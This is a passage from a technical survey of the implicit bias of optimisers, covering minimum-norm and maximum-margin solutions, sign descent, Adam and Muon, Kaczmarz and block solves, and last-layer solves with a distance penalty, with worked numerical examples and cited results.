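Rival accounts of grokking give the norm a smaller role. In one, the network at first keeps its features nearly fixed and begins to change them only later. In another, the jump in test accuracy comes from the gradual formation of useful features, such as the periodic ones that networks use for modular arithmetic. A falling norm could accompany the jump under either account.

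### Stability of minimum-norm deep networks

Stability is another possible link between small weights and good predictions. A training method is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes its predictions, and under mild assumptions stable methods have similar errors on training and new data. Ridge regression is stable, but an unpenalised minimum-norm last layer need not be. In the three-example fit that produced the peak at n = d, an error of 0.1 in a target changed the prediction for (1, 0, 0) from 1 to −9.

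El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) found, in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, that the smallest-norm deep network that fits the data exactly is stable if its early layers are stable and are followed by a layer of nearly rank one. A rank-one layer reduces the early layers' output to a single number, which the remaining layers can only multiply by one constant if it is positive and another if it is negative. Requiring the smallest norm keeps this number away from zero on the training examples, because later layers would need large weights to amplify a tiny number.

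The resulting guarantee is loose. If the layer has exactly rank one, the whole network's prediction changes by at most 1 + 8b^(2L−k+1) times as much as the early layers' output. Here L is the number of layers, k is the position of the rank-one layer, and b limits the norm of each layer in some network that fits the data. With b = 2 and five layers, the factor is 4,097 when the rank-one layer is the second and 1,025 when it is the fourth. El Harzli and colleagues assume that the early layers are stable but do not establish when this is true. They also assume that training finds the network with the smallest weights, which Vardi and Shamir's result does not support for squared loss.

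They support the need for a low-rank layer with a counterexample that uses three layers and two training examples. The inputs (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/10) have targets 1 and −1, and the smallest-weight network that fits them predicts 1 for (1/2, 0). Replacing the first input with (1/4, 0), also with target 1, makes the new smallest-weight network predict 2 for (1/2, 0), even though the part of the network that counts as its stable early layers has not changed. The predicted class is the same in both cases. A linear model's prediction makes the same jump, since its first weight goes from 2 to 4. Two examples with two features allow only one exact linear fit here, so a preference for small weights does not cause the linear model's jump.

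## Optimisers that make a different norm small, 2017 to 2026

Gradient descent from zero reaches the fit with the smallest Frobenius norm because of how it measures the length of a step. Among all small steps of equal length, it takes the one that lowers the loss fastest, and its length is the square root of the sum of squares. Steepest descent generalises this to any norm. With the gradient written as G = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, different norms give these steps:

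| Norm of the step | Steepest-descent step |
|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | along −G, as in gradient descent |
| Sum of the absolute entries | only the weight with the largest gradient changes (coordinate descent) |
| Largest absolute entry | every weight changes by the same amount, −sign(G) (sign descent) |
| Spectral norm, the largest singular value | every singular direction changes by the same amount, −UVᵀ |

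In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) use this scheme to treat several common optimisers as one family.

In the small example, with features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and targets 4 and 5, sign descent from zero first raises all three weights together. At (2, 2, 2) it fits the first example. The third weight keeps rising to fit the second, and the first weight falls to compensate. With very small steps, the methods end here:

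| Method | Weights | Sum of squares | Largest entry | Sum of absolute entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2, 3) | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1, 4) | 17 | 4 | 5 |
| Sign descent | (1.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 14.75 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Each method so far has found the exact fit that is smallest in its own norm, but this does not always happen. Gunasekar and colleagues gave a counterexample for squared loss in which steepest descent misses the smallest fit even as the step size goes to zero. Sign descent can miss it too. If the first example's features become (4, 0, 1) and the targets become −10 and 8, the exact fit whose largest absolute entry is smallest is (−3.5, 4, 4), but sign descent with very small steps ends at (−3.4, 4.4, 3.6). The third weight first decreases, because the first example's error is larger, and later increases. The row-space argument rules out such a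 miss for gradient descent, but it does not carry over to sign descent, because the signs of a vector in the row space need not lie in the row space.

Mirror descent does keep an exact guarantee. It applies the gradient step to a transformed copy of the weights, for instance their logarithms:

log w ← log w + ηΦᵀ(y − Φw).

If the weights start at (1, 1, 1), their logarithms start at zero and stay in the row space, so log w₃ = log w₁ + log w₂, or w₃ = w₁w₂. The only positive exact fit with this property is about (1.24, 2.24, 2.76). Gunasekar and colleagues proved the general result. Each version of mirror descent has a convex function ψ, called its potential, whose gradient is the transformation. The method converges to the exact fit w nearest to its start w₀, where the distance is

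ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀)·(w − w₀).

If ψ is half the squared length, this is half the squared distance and the method is gradient descent. The learning rate and the choice of batches do not change the limit if training reaches an exact fit. But momentum on the weights themselves can change it, and so can the learning rate in natural gradient descent, which matches mirror descent only when the steps are very small.

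### Adam and equal-sized weights

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, with a tiny constant added to the divisor to prevent division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays steady, the ratio is close to +1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size. Theorists therefore often study sign descent in place of Adam, whose averages are hard to analyse.

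Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp, started from zero, all converge to weights of equal size with the signs of Φᵀy if such weights fit the data exactly. This condition always holds when there is only one training example. It fails in the small example because three equal weights predict the same value for both inputs.

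They then constructed data on which this solution fails. Each label is +1 or −1, and the first feature equals the label. Two more features are always 1. Each positive example also has one feature of its own, and each negative example has five, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Weights of ±1/4 fit every label. A new input shares only the first three features with the training examples, so the prediction is (label + 2)/4. This is positive for both classes, so every new negative example is misclassified.

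With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, the minimum-norm solution has a weight of about 0.97 on the first feature and 0.013 on each constant feature. It predicts 0.99 for new positive examples and −0.94 for new negative ones. Its squared norm is about 0.97, compared with 16.4 for the equal-sized weights.

The construction favours the solution with the minimum Frobenius norm because one feature carries the whole signal. If the target depended equally on every feature, equal-sized weights would be exactly right. Wilson and colleagues also trained networks on image classification, character-level text prediction and two grammatical parsing tasks, tuning the learning rates for each method. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, did better on held-out data than the adaptive methods, even when the adaptive methods had a lower training loss. They urged practitioners to reconsider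 adaptive methods, but Adam later became the standard optimiser for training large language models.

### Muon, and why one example cannot separate it from gradient descent

Muon, introduced in 2024, works on whole weight matrices. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M = UΣVᵀ and takes a step along −UVᵀ, so all the singular values of the step are equal. In practice it approximates UVᵀ, so the singular values are only nearly equal.

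Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, worked out where sign descent and an idealised Muon without momentum go when there is one example. Let x be its features and y its targets, both written as columns. Starting from zero, the limits are

sign descent: W = sign(x)yᵀ/(sum of the absolute entries of x)

Muon: W = xyᵀ/‖x‖².

The gradient of the weight from feature i to output j is xᵢ times the error on output j. Sign descent uses only the gradient's sign, so all weights into one output keep the same absolute size as they grow (weights on zero features stay at zero). No exact fit has a smaller largest entry, because an output cannot exceed the largest weight times the sum of the absolute features. Muon's limit has the smallest spectral norm of any exact fit. Both theorems require step sizes that shrink to zero but add up to infinity. With a fixed step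 size, both methods would keep jumping back and forth over the solution, because their steps do not shrink with the error.

For a single input x = (3, 4) with target 25, gradient descent and Muon both end at weights (3, 4), which have a Euclidean norm of 5. Sign descent ends with both weights at 25/7, or about 3.57. Its largest weight is smaller than the 4 in the other solution, but its Euclidean norm is slightly higher, at 5.05.

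For a last layer trained from zero under squared loss, Muon and gradient descent reach the same solution if both converge to an exact fit, whether there is one example or many. Muon's steps stay in the row space of Φ, so its exact fit must be the minimum-Frobenius-norm solution, Φ⁺Y. This solution also has the smallest spectral norm of any exact fit, because adding a null-space part Z to Φ⁺Y adds ZᵀZ to WᵀW, which cannot lower any singular value.

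Muon and gradient descent take different routes. Suppose the small example has two outputs, with targets 3 and 3 for the first and 1 and −1 for the second. The solutions are the columns (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). Muon lengthens both columns at the same speed, so it finishes the shorter second column when it has learned 58 per cent of the first. Gradient descent with small steps has learned only 25 per cent of the second column when it has learned 58 per cent of the first. Stopping the two methods early can therefore give different predictions, and Muon loses some of the protection that slow learning along weak directions gave in the earlier case of near-duplicate examples.

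### Switching optimisers in a language model

Differences can also appear in the hidden layers, where the linear argument does not apply. Qu and colleagues trained two language models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens (pieces of text), one with Muon and one with Adam. They then trained each model further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with each optimiser. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text, averaged over three runs. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

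| First trained with | Fine-tuned with Muon | Fine-tuned with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 14.38 | 14.84 |
| Adam | 15.13 | 14.95 |

Keeping the same optimiser was better both times, by about 3 per cent for the Muon model and 1 per cent for the Adam model. In a larger test on Llama 2-7B, which Meta had trained with Adam, fine-tuning on mathematics gave 61.7 per cent accuracy with Adam and 57.4 per cent with Muon. The two optimisers performed almost equally well on commonsense questions.

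Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to the two optimisers' different biases, which leave different structures in the weights. They model fine-tuning as finding a small correction to the trained weights, where each optimiser finds the correction that is smallest in its own norm. From this they derive an upper bound on the damage to an example learned earlier. An upper bound does not show that the mismatched optimiser does more damage, so most of the support for their explanation comes from the experiments.

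LoRA, which freezes the trained weights and learns a low-rank addition to them, narrowed the gap between the optimisers to 0.28 for the Muon model and 0.05 for the Adam model. But both LoRA runs on the Adam model (15.18 with Adam and 15.23 with Muon) were worse than full fine-tuning with the mismatched optimiser.

None of this is direct evidence about last layers. The standard practice with Muon is to train the output layer with Adam, as Qu and colleagues did when they fully fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, so the last layer of a model trained "with Muon" usually has Adam's bias.

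### Flat spectra

*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) studied Muon on ΦW = Y itself. It claims that Muon favours flat spectra, meaning weight matrices with nearly equal singular values. According to the paper, AI wrote all of it except one section, in which the three human authors describe how they produced the paper.

The main theorem concerns an idealised motion along the set of exact fits. Each step projects the matrix UVᵀ, from the singular value decomposition of W itself, onto the null space and subtracts a small multiple of the result from W. The i-th singular value then falls at a rate ηαᵢ, where αᵢ is the squared length of the part of the i-th left singular vector in the null space. The spectrum becomes flatter only if the large singular values fall sufficiently faster than the small ones. If the singular values are 3, 1 and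 1 and all fall by 0.5, they become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which is less flat.

To connect this motion with Muon, the paper assumes that the gradient and the weights share their singular vectors, at least approximately. But for ΦW = Y, the gradient's left singular vectors lie in the row space of Φ, so if the weights share them, every αᵢ is zero and nothing moves. The same holds with momentum, which is a sum of past gradients. The theorem therefore describes a motion that Muon cannot make in this problem, though the paper acknowledges that the theorem is not about literal Muon at zero loss.

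Its experiments on matrix sensing are more informative, because each measurement is a weighted sum of all the entries of W and updates need not stay in one row space. Over ten random problems, the sum of the singular values of Muon's solution was 1.29 to 2.02 times the smallest possible, which counts against the idea that Muon is biased toward low-rank solutions.

In tests on small networks, Muon had a lower validation loss than AdamW on a language model, but AdamW did better on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Beneventano and colleagues suggest that flat spectra help when many directions need to stay active. The evidence is thin, since the paper gives no loss values for this comparison in its text. The figure meant to show the key alignment measurement is a placeholder, and none of the paper's four theorems is the entropy theorem mentioned in its abstract.

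### Under cross-entropy, only the direction settles

Under cross-entropy, a linear classifier that gets every training example right can always lower the loss by doubling its weights, so the weights grow without limit. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that under gradient descent the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the margin is the smallest value of label times output over the training examples, divided by the norm of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the role of the maximum margin here to that of the minimum norm in regression.

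The maximum-margin direction can coincide with the minimum-norm fit. If the two inputs in the small example have labels +1 and −1, the maximum-margin direction is (1, −1, 0), which is also the minimum-norm fit to targets of 1 and −1, because both inputs lie exactly at the margin. Inputs further from the boundary do not affect the maximum-margin direction, but squared loss would still force their outputs to 1 or −1.

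Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. If it starts at (1, 1, −1) with a learning rate of 1, the weights become (1, 1, −1) + s(1, −1, 0), where s is about 6.9 after 1,000 updates and 13.8 after a million. The null-space part never changes, but its share of the weights shrinks as s grows. The angle to the maximum-margin direction is about 10 degrees after 1,000 updates and still 5 degrees after a million.

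The link between optimiser and norm is simpler here than under squared loss. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent in any norm converges to the maximum margin measured in that norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this kind of result to networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the overall size of the weights. Adam is biased toward a large margin relative to the largest weight, and Muon toward a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer. The theorems require smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and assume that the direction of the weights converges. They guarantee only that this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, which a direction without the largest margin can also satisfy.

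Gronich and Vardi leave out Adam's tiny constant and assume that Muon computes UVᵀ exactly. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved in October 2026 that such details change Muon's limit. Muon as implemented divides its input by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, normally 10⁻⁷. It then applies the polynomial

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

five times to each singular value s, which brings most values near 1. As the loss falls, the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than ε, and the singular values after the division become tiny. For tiny s only the first term matters, so five rounds multiply every value by about 3.4445⁵, or 485. The step is then a multiple of the gradient, as in gradient descent, and the weights converge to the Frobenius maximum margin.

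Their simplest case has one example, with the score 2W₁₁ + W₂₂. The Frobenius margin is largest when W₁₁ is twice W₂₂, and the spectral margin is largest when they are equal. With ε above zero, the ratio W₁₁/W₂₂ moved towards 2 in their simulations. With ε at zero and five rounds of the polynomial, it stayed between 0.56 and 0.75, so W₂₂ got the larger weight despite having the weaker feature, and neither margin was maximised. They can restore the maximum spectral margin with a cubic polynomial, but the number of rounds has to grow with training, to 35 after 1,000 updates.

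The result may describe a stage that ordinary training never reaches. With ε at 10⁻⁷, the step becomes proportional to the gradient only when the gradient's norm is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the noise from sampling batches would normally keep the norm far higher. In the simulations, this change happened earlier when ε was larger. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers trained on all the data at once.

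Batch size matters more for these methods than for gradient descent. In normalised steepest descent, a batch that the model already fits well moves the weights as far as one with large errors. Li and colleagues prove that, without momentum, such methods are guaranteed to separate the classes only if every step uses all the data. With momentum, training on small batches comes close to the full-data maximum margin, and gets closer as the batch size or momentum increases. They also construct data on which training with one example per step and no momentum converges to a fundamentally different solution.

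## Solving the last layer on small batches, 1937 to 2026

Training usually uses batches of data, and the batch size determines how many directions in weight space remain free after solving for the last layer's weights. A last layer with 512 features and 10 outputs has 5,120 weights, and a batch of B examples gives 10B equations. The table is for batches whose feature vectors are as linearly independent as their number allows.

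| Batch size | Equations | Free directions | Surplus equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 320 | 4,800 | 0 |
| 256 | 2,560 | 2,560 | 0 |
| 512 | 5,120 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 20,480 | 0 | 15,360 |

With fewer than 512 examples, infinitely many weight matrices fit the batch exactly. The one with the smallest norm, Φ⁺Y, depends only on this batch. The exact fit nearest to the current weights also keeps some of what the layer learned from earlier batches.

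### One example at a time

In 1937 Stefan Kaczmarz proposed solving a linear system by taking one equation at a time and moving to its nearest solution. According to Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, this is the earliest known example of stochastic gradient descent, which uses only one or a few examples per step. For an example with features x and target y, the update is

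w ← w + x(y − x·w)/‖x‖².

The smallest change to the weights that makes the prediction for an example (x, y) exactly y is a gradient step on that example with learning rate 1/‖x‖². In the small example, the feature vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so this rate is 0.5 for both.

| Step | Example fitted | Weights | Squared distance from (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (0, 0, 0) | 14 |
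| 1 | first | (2, 0, 2) | 6 |
| 2 | second | (2, 1.5, 3.5) | 1.5 |
| 3 | first | (1.25, 1.5, 2.75) | 0.375 |

Each step spoils the previous step's fit. Fitting the second example moves the prediction for the first from 4 to 5.5. The weights still get closer to the solution, because each step is perpendicular to the set of weights that fit the current example, and that set contains every exact fit to all the data. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance to any exact fit falls by the squared error divided by ‖x‖². In step 1 it falls by 16/2 = 8, from 14 to 6.

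If the weights start at zero, they stay in the row space and converge to the minimum-norm solution. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves this for the version that picks examples at random, and gives a convergence rate.

The speed depends on the angle between the feature vectors. In the small example, the cosine of that angle is 1/2, so each step after the first halves the distance. For the near-duplicates (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0.01, 1), the cosine is 0.999975, and halving the distance takes about 28,000 steps.

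Thomas Strohmer and Roman Vershynin showed in 2009 that picking the equations at random makes convergence reliable, at a rate that depends on the condition number. Dereziński and Dong wanted a guarantee that holds however large the condition number is. They proved that after T random steps from zero, the expected sum of squared training errors is at most

3‖Φ‖_F²‖w*‖²/T,

where w* is the minimum-norm solution. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) had guaranteed only a rate of 1/T^(3/4). Two AI models found the proof. Gemini connected the problem to a branch of functional analysis, though it cited a theorem that does not exist, and ChatGPT then proved the bound.

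The simplest case of the argument shows why the guarantee does not depend on the condition number. Suppose each step multiplies the squared gap along some direction by a factor q on average. After T steps, that direction contributes to the training error in proportion to (1 − q)q^T, which never exceeds 1/(T + 1) for any q between 0 and 1. A direction that the method learns slowly also has little effect on the training predictions. The guarantee therefore covers the training error but not the distance to the minimum-norm weights, which can remain large long after the predictions are nearly right.

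### Several examples at a time

The same idea works for a batch. If Φ and Y now hold only the batch's features and targets, the smallest change that fits all of them is

W ← W + Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹(Y − ΦW).

This update applies the minimum-norm formula to the current errors instead of the targets. Numerical analysts call it the block Kaczmarz method, which goes back to a 1980 paper by Tommy Elfving. If the batch contains every example, the method reaches the solution in one step.

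With 32 examples and 512 features, a step changes each output's weights only within a 32-dimensional space and leaves the other 480 dimensions unchanged. These are the free directions in the first table, and along them the weights keep the contributions of earlier batches. With 512 or more examples there are no free directions. The formula still works if Φ⁺ replaces Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹, but the old W cancels out and the result is Φ⁺Y.

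Solving each small batch afresh also discards the earlier batches, but with much less benefit. In the small example, with one example per batch, the weights alternate forever between (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2.5, 2.5). The first set of weights predicts 2 for the second example, and the second set predicts 2.5 for the first. With 512 independent features of equal variance, each fresh minimum-norm solution on 32 examples loses 94 per cent of the signal.

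Fitting new data from the current weights can also worsen the fit to earlier data, as the prediction of 5.5 for the first example showed. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) applies its convergence rates to Kaczmarz steps and to forgetting in continual learning, where a model trains on one task after another. If a linear model fits each task exactly before moving on, training on each task is one block Kaczmarz step.

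Ordinary training takes a single gradient step on each batch instead of solving it, and then larger batches help only up to a point. Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, derived a critical batch size for squared loss when an exact fit exists:

(largest ‖x‖² in the data) / (largest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ/n).

Below this size, one step on m examples makes about as much progress as m steps on one example each, provided the learning rate rises with m. Above it, one step makes about as much progress as a step on all the data. In the earlier case of benign overfitting, with 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the critical size is about 30. A gradient step on all the data would take more than 30 times as much computation as a step on 30 examples and make little more progress.

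In their experiments on real data, the critical size was typically several orders of magnitude smaller than the data set. They also proved that a batch size of one needs the fewest gradient computations, so larger batches save time only when the computer can process the examples in parallel. The saturation above the critical size applies to gradient steps, whereas an exact solve keeps improving with more examples because it removes the effect of unequal singular values within the batch.

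### Noisy targets

When there are no more examples than features and the rows are independent, Kaczmarz steps converge to an exact fit, noise included, but they can take a very long time. Take the third example from the discussion of the peak at n = d, with features (1, 1, 2.01) and a target of 9.13 instead of 9.03. The only exact fit to all three examples is (−9, −8, 13). Starting from (1, 2, 3), a step on the third example alone gives about (1.02, 2.02, 3.03). It takes roughly 600,000 steps on randomly chosen single examples to cover half the distance to (−9, −8, 13), while a block step on all three examples gets there immediately. Small batches and a limited number of steps therefore protect against this kind of noise, as early stopping does.

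When no exact fit exists, the weights never converge, as with gradient descent on batches. If the input (1, 0, 1) appears twice, with targets 4 and 5, the weights jump between (2, 0, 2) and (2.5, 0, 2.5), while the best compromise is (2.25, 0, 2.25). Batches with more examples than features have the same problem, because each solve gives the least-squares answer for its own noisy batch. The jumps are largest when the batch size is close to the number of features, d, where noise distorts a single solve most.

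### Solving the batches and then combining them

Instead of updating one set of weights, one can solve every batch separately and treat the solutions as new data. Stein Ioushua, Hasidim and colleagues (2023), in *Batches Stabilize the Minimum Norm Risk in High-Dimensional Overparametrized Linear Regression*, proposed this method, which has three steps:

1. Split the n examples into batches of b and compute the minimum-norm solution ŵ of each batch.
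2. Use each ŵ as the feature vector of a new example, with target ‖ŵ‖².
3. Compute the minimum-norm solution of these n/b equations.

Each ŵ from the first step is a weighted sum of its batch's feature vectors, so its target should be the same weighted sum of the batch's targets, which equals ‖ŵ‖². If the two data points in the small example form one batch, ŵ is (1, 2, 3), the new target is 14, and the final solution is again (1, 2, 3).

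With the noisy third example, the method gives much smaller weights. When the first two examples are in one batch and the third is in another, the final weights are about (1.16, 1.87, 3.03) instead of (−9, −8, 13). The method no longer fits every target, since it predicts 4.20 and 4.90 for the first two examples. It replaces three nearly dependent equations with two that are easier to satisfy.

Stein Ioushua and colleagues analysed the method for independent Gaussian features of equal variance, letting n and d grow with d/n fixed at γ. Writing ξ for SNR/(1 + SNR), they proved that the error is at most

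(γb − 1)/(γb + (b − 1)ξ) + ((1 − ξ)/ξ)·(b − (b − 1)ξ)/(γb − 1).

The first term bounds the lost signal, and the second bounds the error from noise. At b = 1 the bound equals the known error of one full solve. The table gives the bound for an SNR of 4, scaled so that predicting zero has an error of 1. The last row gives the error of ridge regression with the best penalty.

| Batch size b | γ = 1.1 | γ = 2 |
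|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as one full solve) | 2.59 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Ridge regression | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Even batches of two examples remove almost all of the peak. One reason is that the last step has only n/b equations for d unknowns, which keeps it away from the point where the two numbers are equal and the peak occurs. Discarding examples would have a similar effect, but at this SNR it can do no better than 0.75. The batch solutions do better because each one points partly towards the true weights.

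If all the feature vectors were perpendicular to one another, the batch method and the full solve would give the same result for every b. Stein Ioushua and colleagues therefore attribute part of the gain to the slight overlap between the spaces that different batches span.

The best batch size grows with the noise and shrinks as γ rises. For an SNR below about 1.83, the bound keeps falling as b increases. In simulations at γ = 1.5, one full solve was best once the SNR exceeded about 13. With an SNR below 1, the method does worse than predicting zero, and so does the full solve. Multiplying the final weights by ξ corrects this, and at γ = 1.1 and an SNR of 4 it also lowers the bound to about 0.56.

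Averaging is the more common way to combine batch solutions when several computers share the data. It fails for small batches because each solution contains only a tiny part of the signal, and averaging does not put the parts together. In simulations with 400 examples in batches of two, averaging did little better than predicting zero. With two batches of 200, averaging did better than the unshrunk method except at high signal-to-noise ratios. The shrunk version of that method did better than both, except very close to the point where its own error peaks.

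Tuned ridge regression had the lowest error throughout, and the shrunk method approached it only at low SNR. The batch method is therefore mainly useful when one machine cannot hold or transmit all the data. The analysis assumes that all features have equal variance, which is not true of real networks.

### Solving for the whole network on each batch

The Gauss–Newton method applies the batch solve to all layers at once. It uses the linearised network, in which J holds the rate of change of every output with respect to every parameter, and updates the parameters by

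θ ← θ − αJ⁺g,

where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs and α is the learning rate. For squared loss (halved) and α = 1, this is a block Kaczmarz step with J in place of Φ.

Computing J⁺ for a large network is usually infeasible, so earlier experiments approximated it, which made their results hard to interpret. *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues, 2024) avoids approximation by using reversible networks, in which each layer's input can be recovered exactly from its output. One pass through the reversed network gives most of the inverse. The rest comes from solving one least-squares problem per half-layer, on 8,000 features from fixed random weights. A batch has only 1,024 images, so the rows of features, one per image, can be linearly independent. This inverse may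 not be the one that gives the smallest total change to the weights, but Buffelli and colleagues proved that every such inverse gives the same loss at each point in training when the steps are very small.

They trained networks with 12 million parameters on MNIST and 147 million on CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy. On a fixed set of 1,024 images, Gauss–Newton reduced the training loss much faster than Adam or plain gradient descent. On the full data sets, in batches of 1,024, it made good progress at first on both training and test loss, then stalled on both. On CIFAR-10 its training loss was no better after 1,000 passes through the data than after 50, and plain gradient descent eventually overtook it.

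To find out why, Buffelli and colleagues measured the loss on each batch just before and after the update on that batch. Gauss–Newton lowered it far more than the other methods, especially early on, and the difference persisted for 80 passes, well after the overall loss had stalled. Its updates fit each batch in a way that did not help with the others. A batch of 1,024 images with ten outputs gives only 10,240 equations for 147 million parameters, so many different updates can fit the same batch.

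None of these remedies removed the problem:

- smaller learning rates, and different scales for the starting weights
- weight decay
- adding 1 per cent of the largest singular value to every singular value, or dropping those below 1 per cent of it
- adding random noise to the matrix before inverting it
- starting from a network that Adam had already trained for 50 passes

In the last case, the loss again stalled above the level reached by continuing with Adam. Switching from Gauss–Newton to Adam caused no such difficulty. The pattern was the same on two regression data sets, one on wine and one on superconductors.

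Buffelli and colleagues suggest that the method generalises badly because it does not learn new features. They found that the network's internal representations hardly changed during training under Gauss–Newton, even though the weights moved about as far as under Adam, which did change the representations. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the representations also hardly changed under plain gradient descent, which ended with a lower training loss.

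Linear theory does not predict the stall either. If the features are fixed and an exact fit to the whole data set exists, a block Kaczmarz step never moves the weights further from that fit. The random crops that Buffelli and colleagues applied to the CIFAR-10 images may partly explain the stall, since the crops changed the equations on every pass. The stall was milder on MNIST, where they used no crops.

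### A penalty on the distance from the previous weights

In the experiments mentioned earlier, Galashov and colleagues solved only the last layer on each batch and kept each solution close to the previous one. If Wₜ holds the current last layer, they choose the new W to minimise

‖Y − ΦW‖² + λ‖W − Wₜ‖².

The penalty resembles that of ridge regression but pulls W towards the previous solution instead of towards zero. The minimum is

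W = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹(ΦᵀY + λWₜ),

which one can rearrange into

W = Wₜ + Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Y − ΦWₜ).

This is the block Kaczmarz step with λ added to the diagonal of the Gram matrix. As λ goes to zero, it becomes the exact step. When λ is much larger than the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, it is nearly a gradient step with learning rate 1/λ. For any positive λ, it removes a share σ²/(σ² + λ) of the remaining error along each singular direction of the batch, where σ is the singular value for that direction.

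For the repeated input with targets 4 and 5, λ = 18 makes each step remove a tenth of the error. The predictions then settle between 4.47 and 4.53 instead of jumping between 4 and 5. The method averages over batches without storing them.

Galashov and colleagues reach the same formula by treating the best last-layer weights as slowly drifting. They assume that the targets have noise of variance σ_Y² and that the best weights change between steps by random amounts of variance σ_W². The standard way to track such weights is the Kalman filter, which also keeps a matrix describing the uncertainty of all the weights. For 512 features and 10 outputs, that matrix would have 26 million entries. Dropping it leaves the update above with λ = σ_Y²/σ_W², so λ should be larger when the targets are noisier and smaller when the features change faster.

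The penalty does not depend on the backbone, so the shortcut from variable projection still works, and training need not differentiate through the solve. But λ also has a second job here. The errors that remain on the batch after the solve are

λ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Y − ΦWₜ),

and the backbone learns only from these. With λ = 0 and fewer examples than features, they are all zero, as in variable projection without a penalty.

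The penalty does not pull W towards zero, so a null-space component in the starting weights can remain. Galashov and colleagues found that starting the last layer at zero generally worked best when plain gradient descent trained the backbone, but with Adam on QM9 it was worse than the usual random starts.

### Results by batch size

The main network for the QM9 molecules had 256 features in its last hidden layer. Solving each batch afresh with a ridge penalty was unstable and failed to reach a reasonable error with small batches. It matched the method with the distance penalty only at a batch size of 2,048, or eight examples per feature. The distance penalty worked at every batch size, but smaller batches needed a larger λ. A λ of about 1,000 worked well across settings.

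The table gives the mean squared test error with batches of 128, averaged over three runs, for different optimisers on the backbone.

| Backbone optimiser | Ordinary training | Solved last layer, distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Adam | 0.811 | 0.818 |
| L-BFGS | 12.6 | 0.8 |

Solving the last layer brings the weaker optimisers to the level that Adam reaches without it. With Adam, a rule that lowers λ when the features are changing quickly gave a modest improvement, to 0.795.

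The advantage grew with the number of features. The next table varies only the last hidden layer, again with batches of 128.

| Features | Ordinary training | Solved last layer, distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| 1,024 | 1.62 | 0.83 |
| 4,096 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

With 4,096 features, a batch leaves almost 4,000 free directions per output, and the solved layer still predicts as well as it does with 256. But the gain depended on the backbone's depth. With two hidden layers, the two methods had errors of 1.74 and 0.93, while with six or nine they were about equal.

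A batch can determine less about the last layer's weights than its number of rows suggests. Galashov and colleagues trained a Fourier neural operator, a network that maps one function to another, to predict how a fluid's velocity along a line changes over time. The same last layer, with 128 features, produces the output at each of 256 grid points, so each function in a batch supplies 256 rows. With two functions per batch, there were 512 rows, four times the number of features, but fresh ridge solves still failed, while the distance penalty worked. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve have similar features, which is probably why the 512 rows determined much less than 512 independent ones would.

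A third experiment tested whether the running last layer accumulates information from earlier batches. It used instrumental variable regression, which estimates the effect of a cause on an outcome when a hidden factor influences both. An existing method solves two last layers in turn and re-estimates them on all 10,000 training examples for the final evaluation. With the distance penalty, the running last layers gave nearly the same test error as re-estimated ones. For small batches, the method with the penalty also had a lower error than the existing one.

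### Cost and classification

Galashov and colleagues solve the d-by-d system, where d is the number of features. This takes little computation compared with a deep backbone. With 256 features, a batch size of 2,048 and 32 hidden layers of 2,048 units, each step took 3.6 per cent longer than in ordinary training. The extra memory holds one d-by-d matrix, which takes 64 megabytes for 4,096 features.

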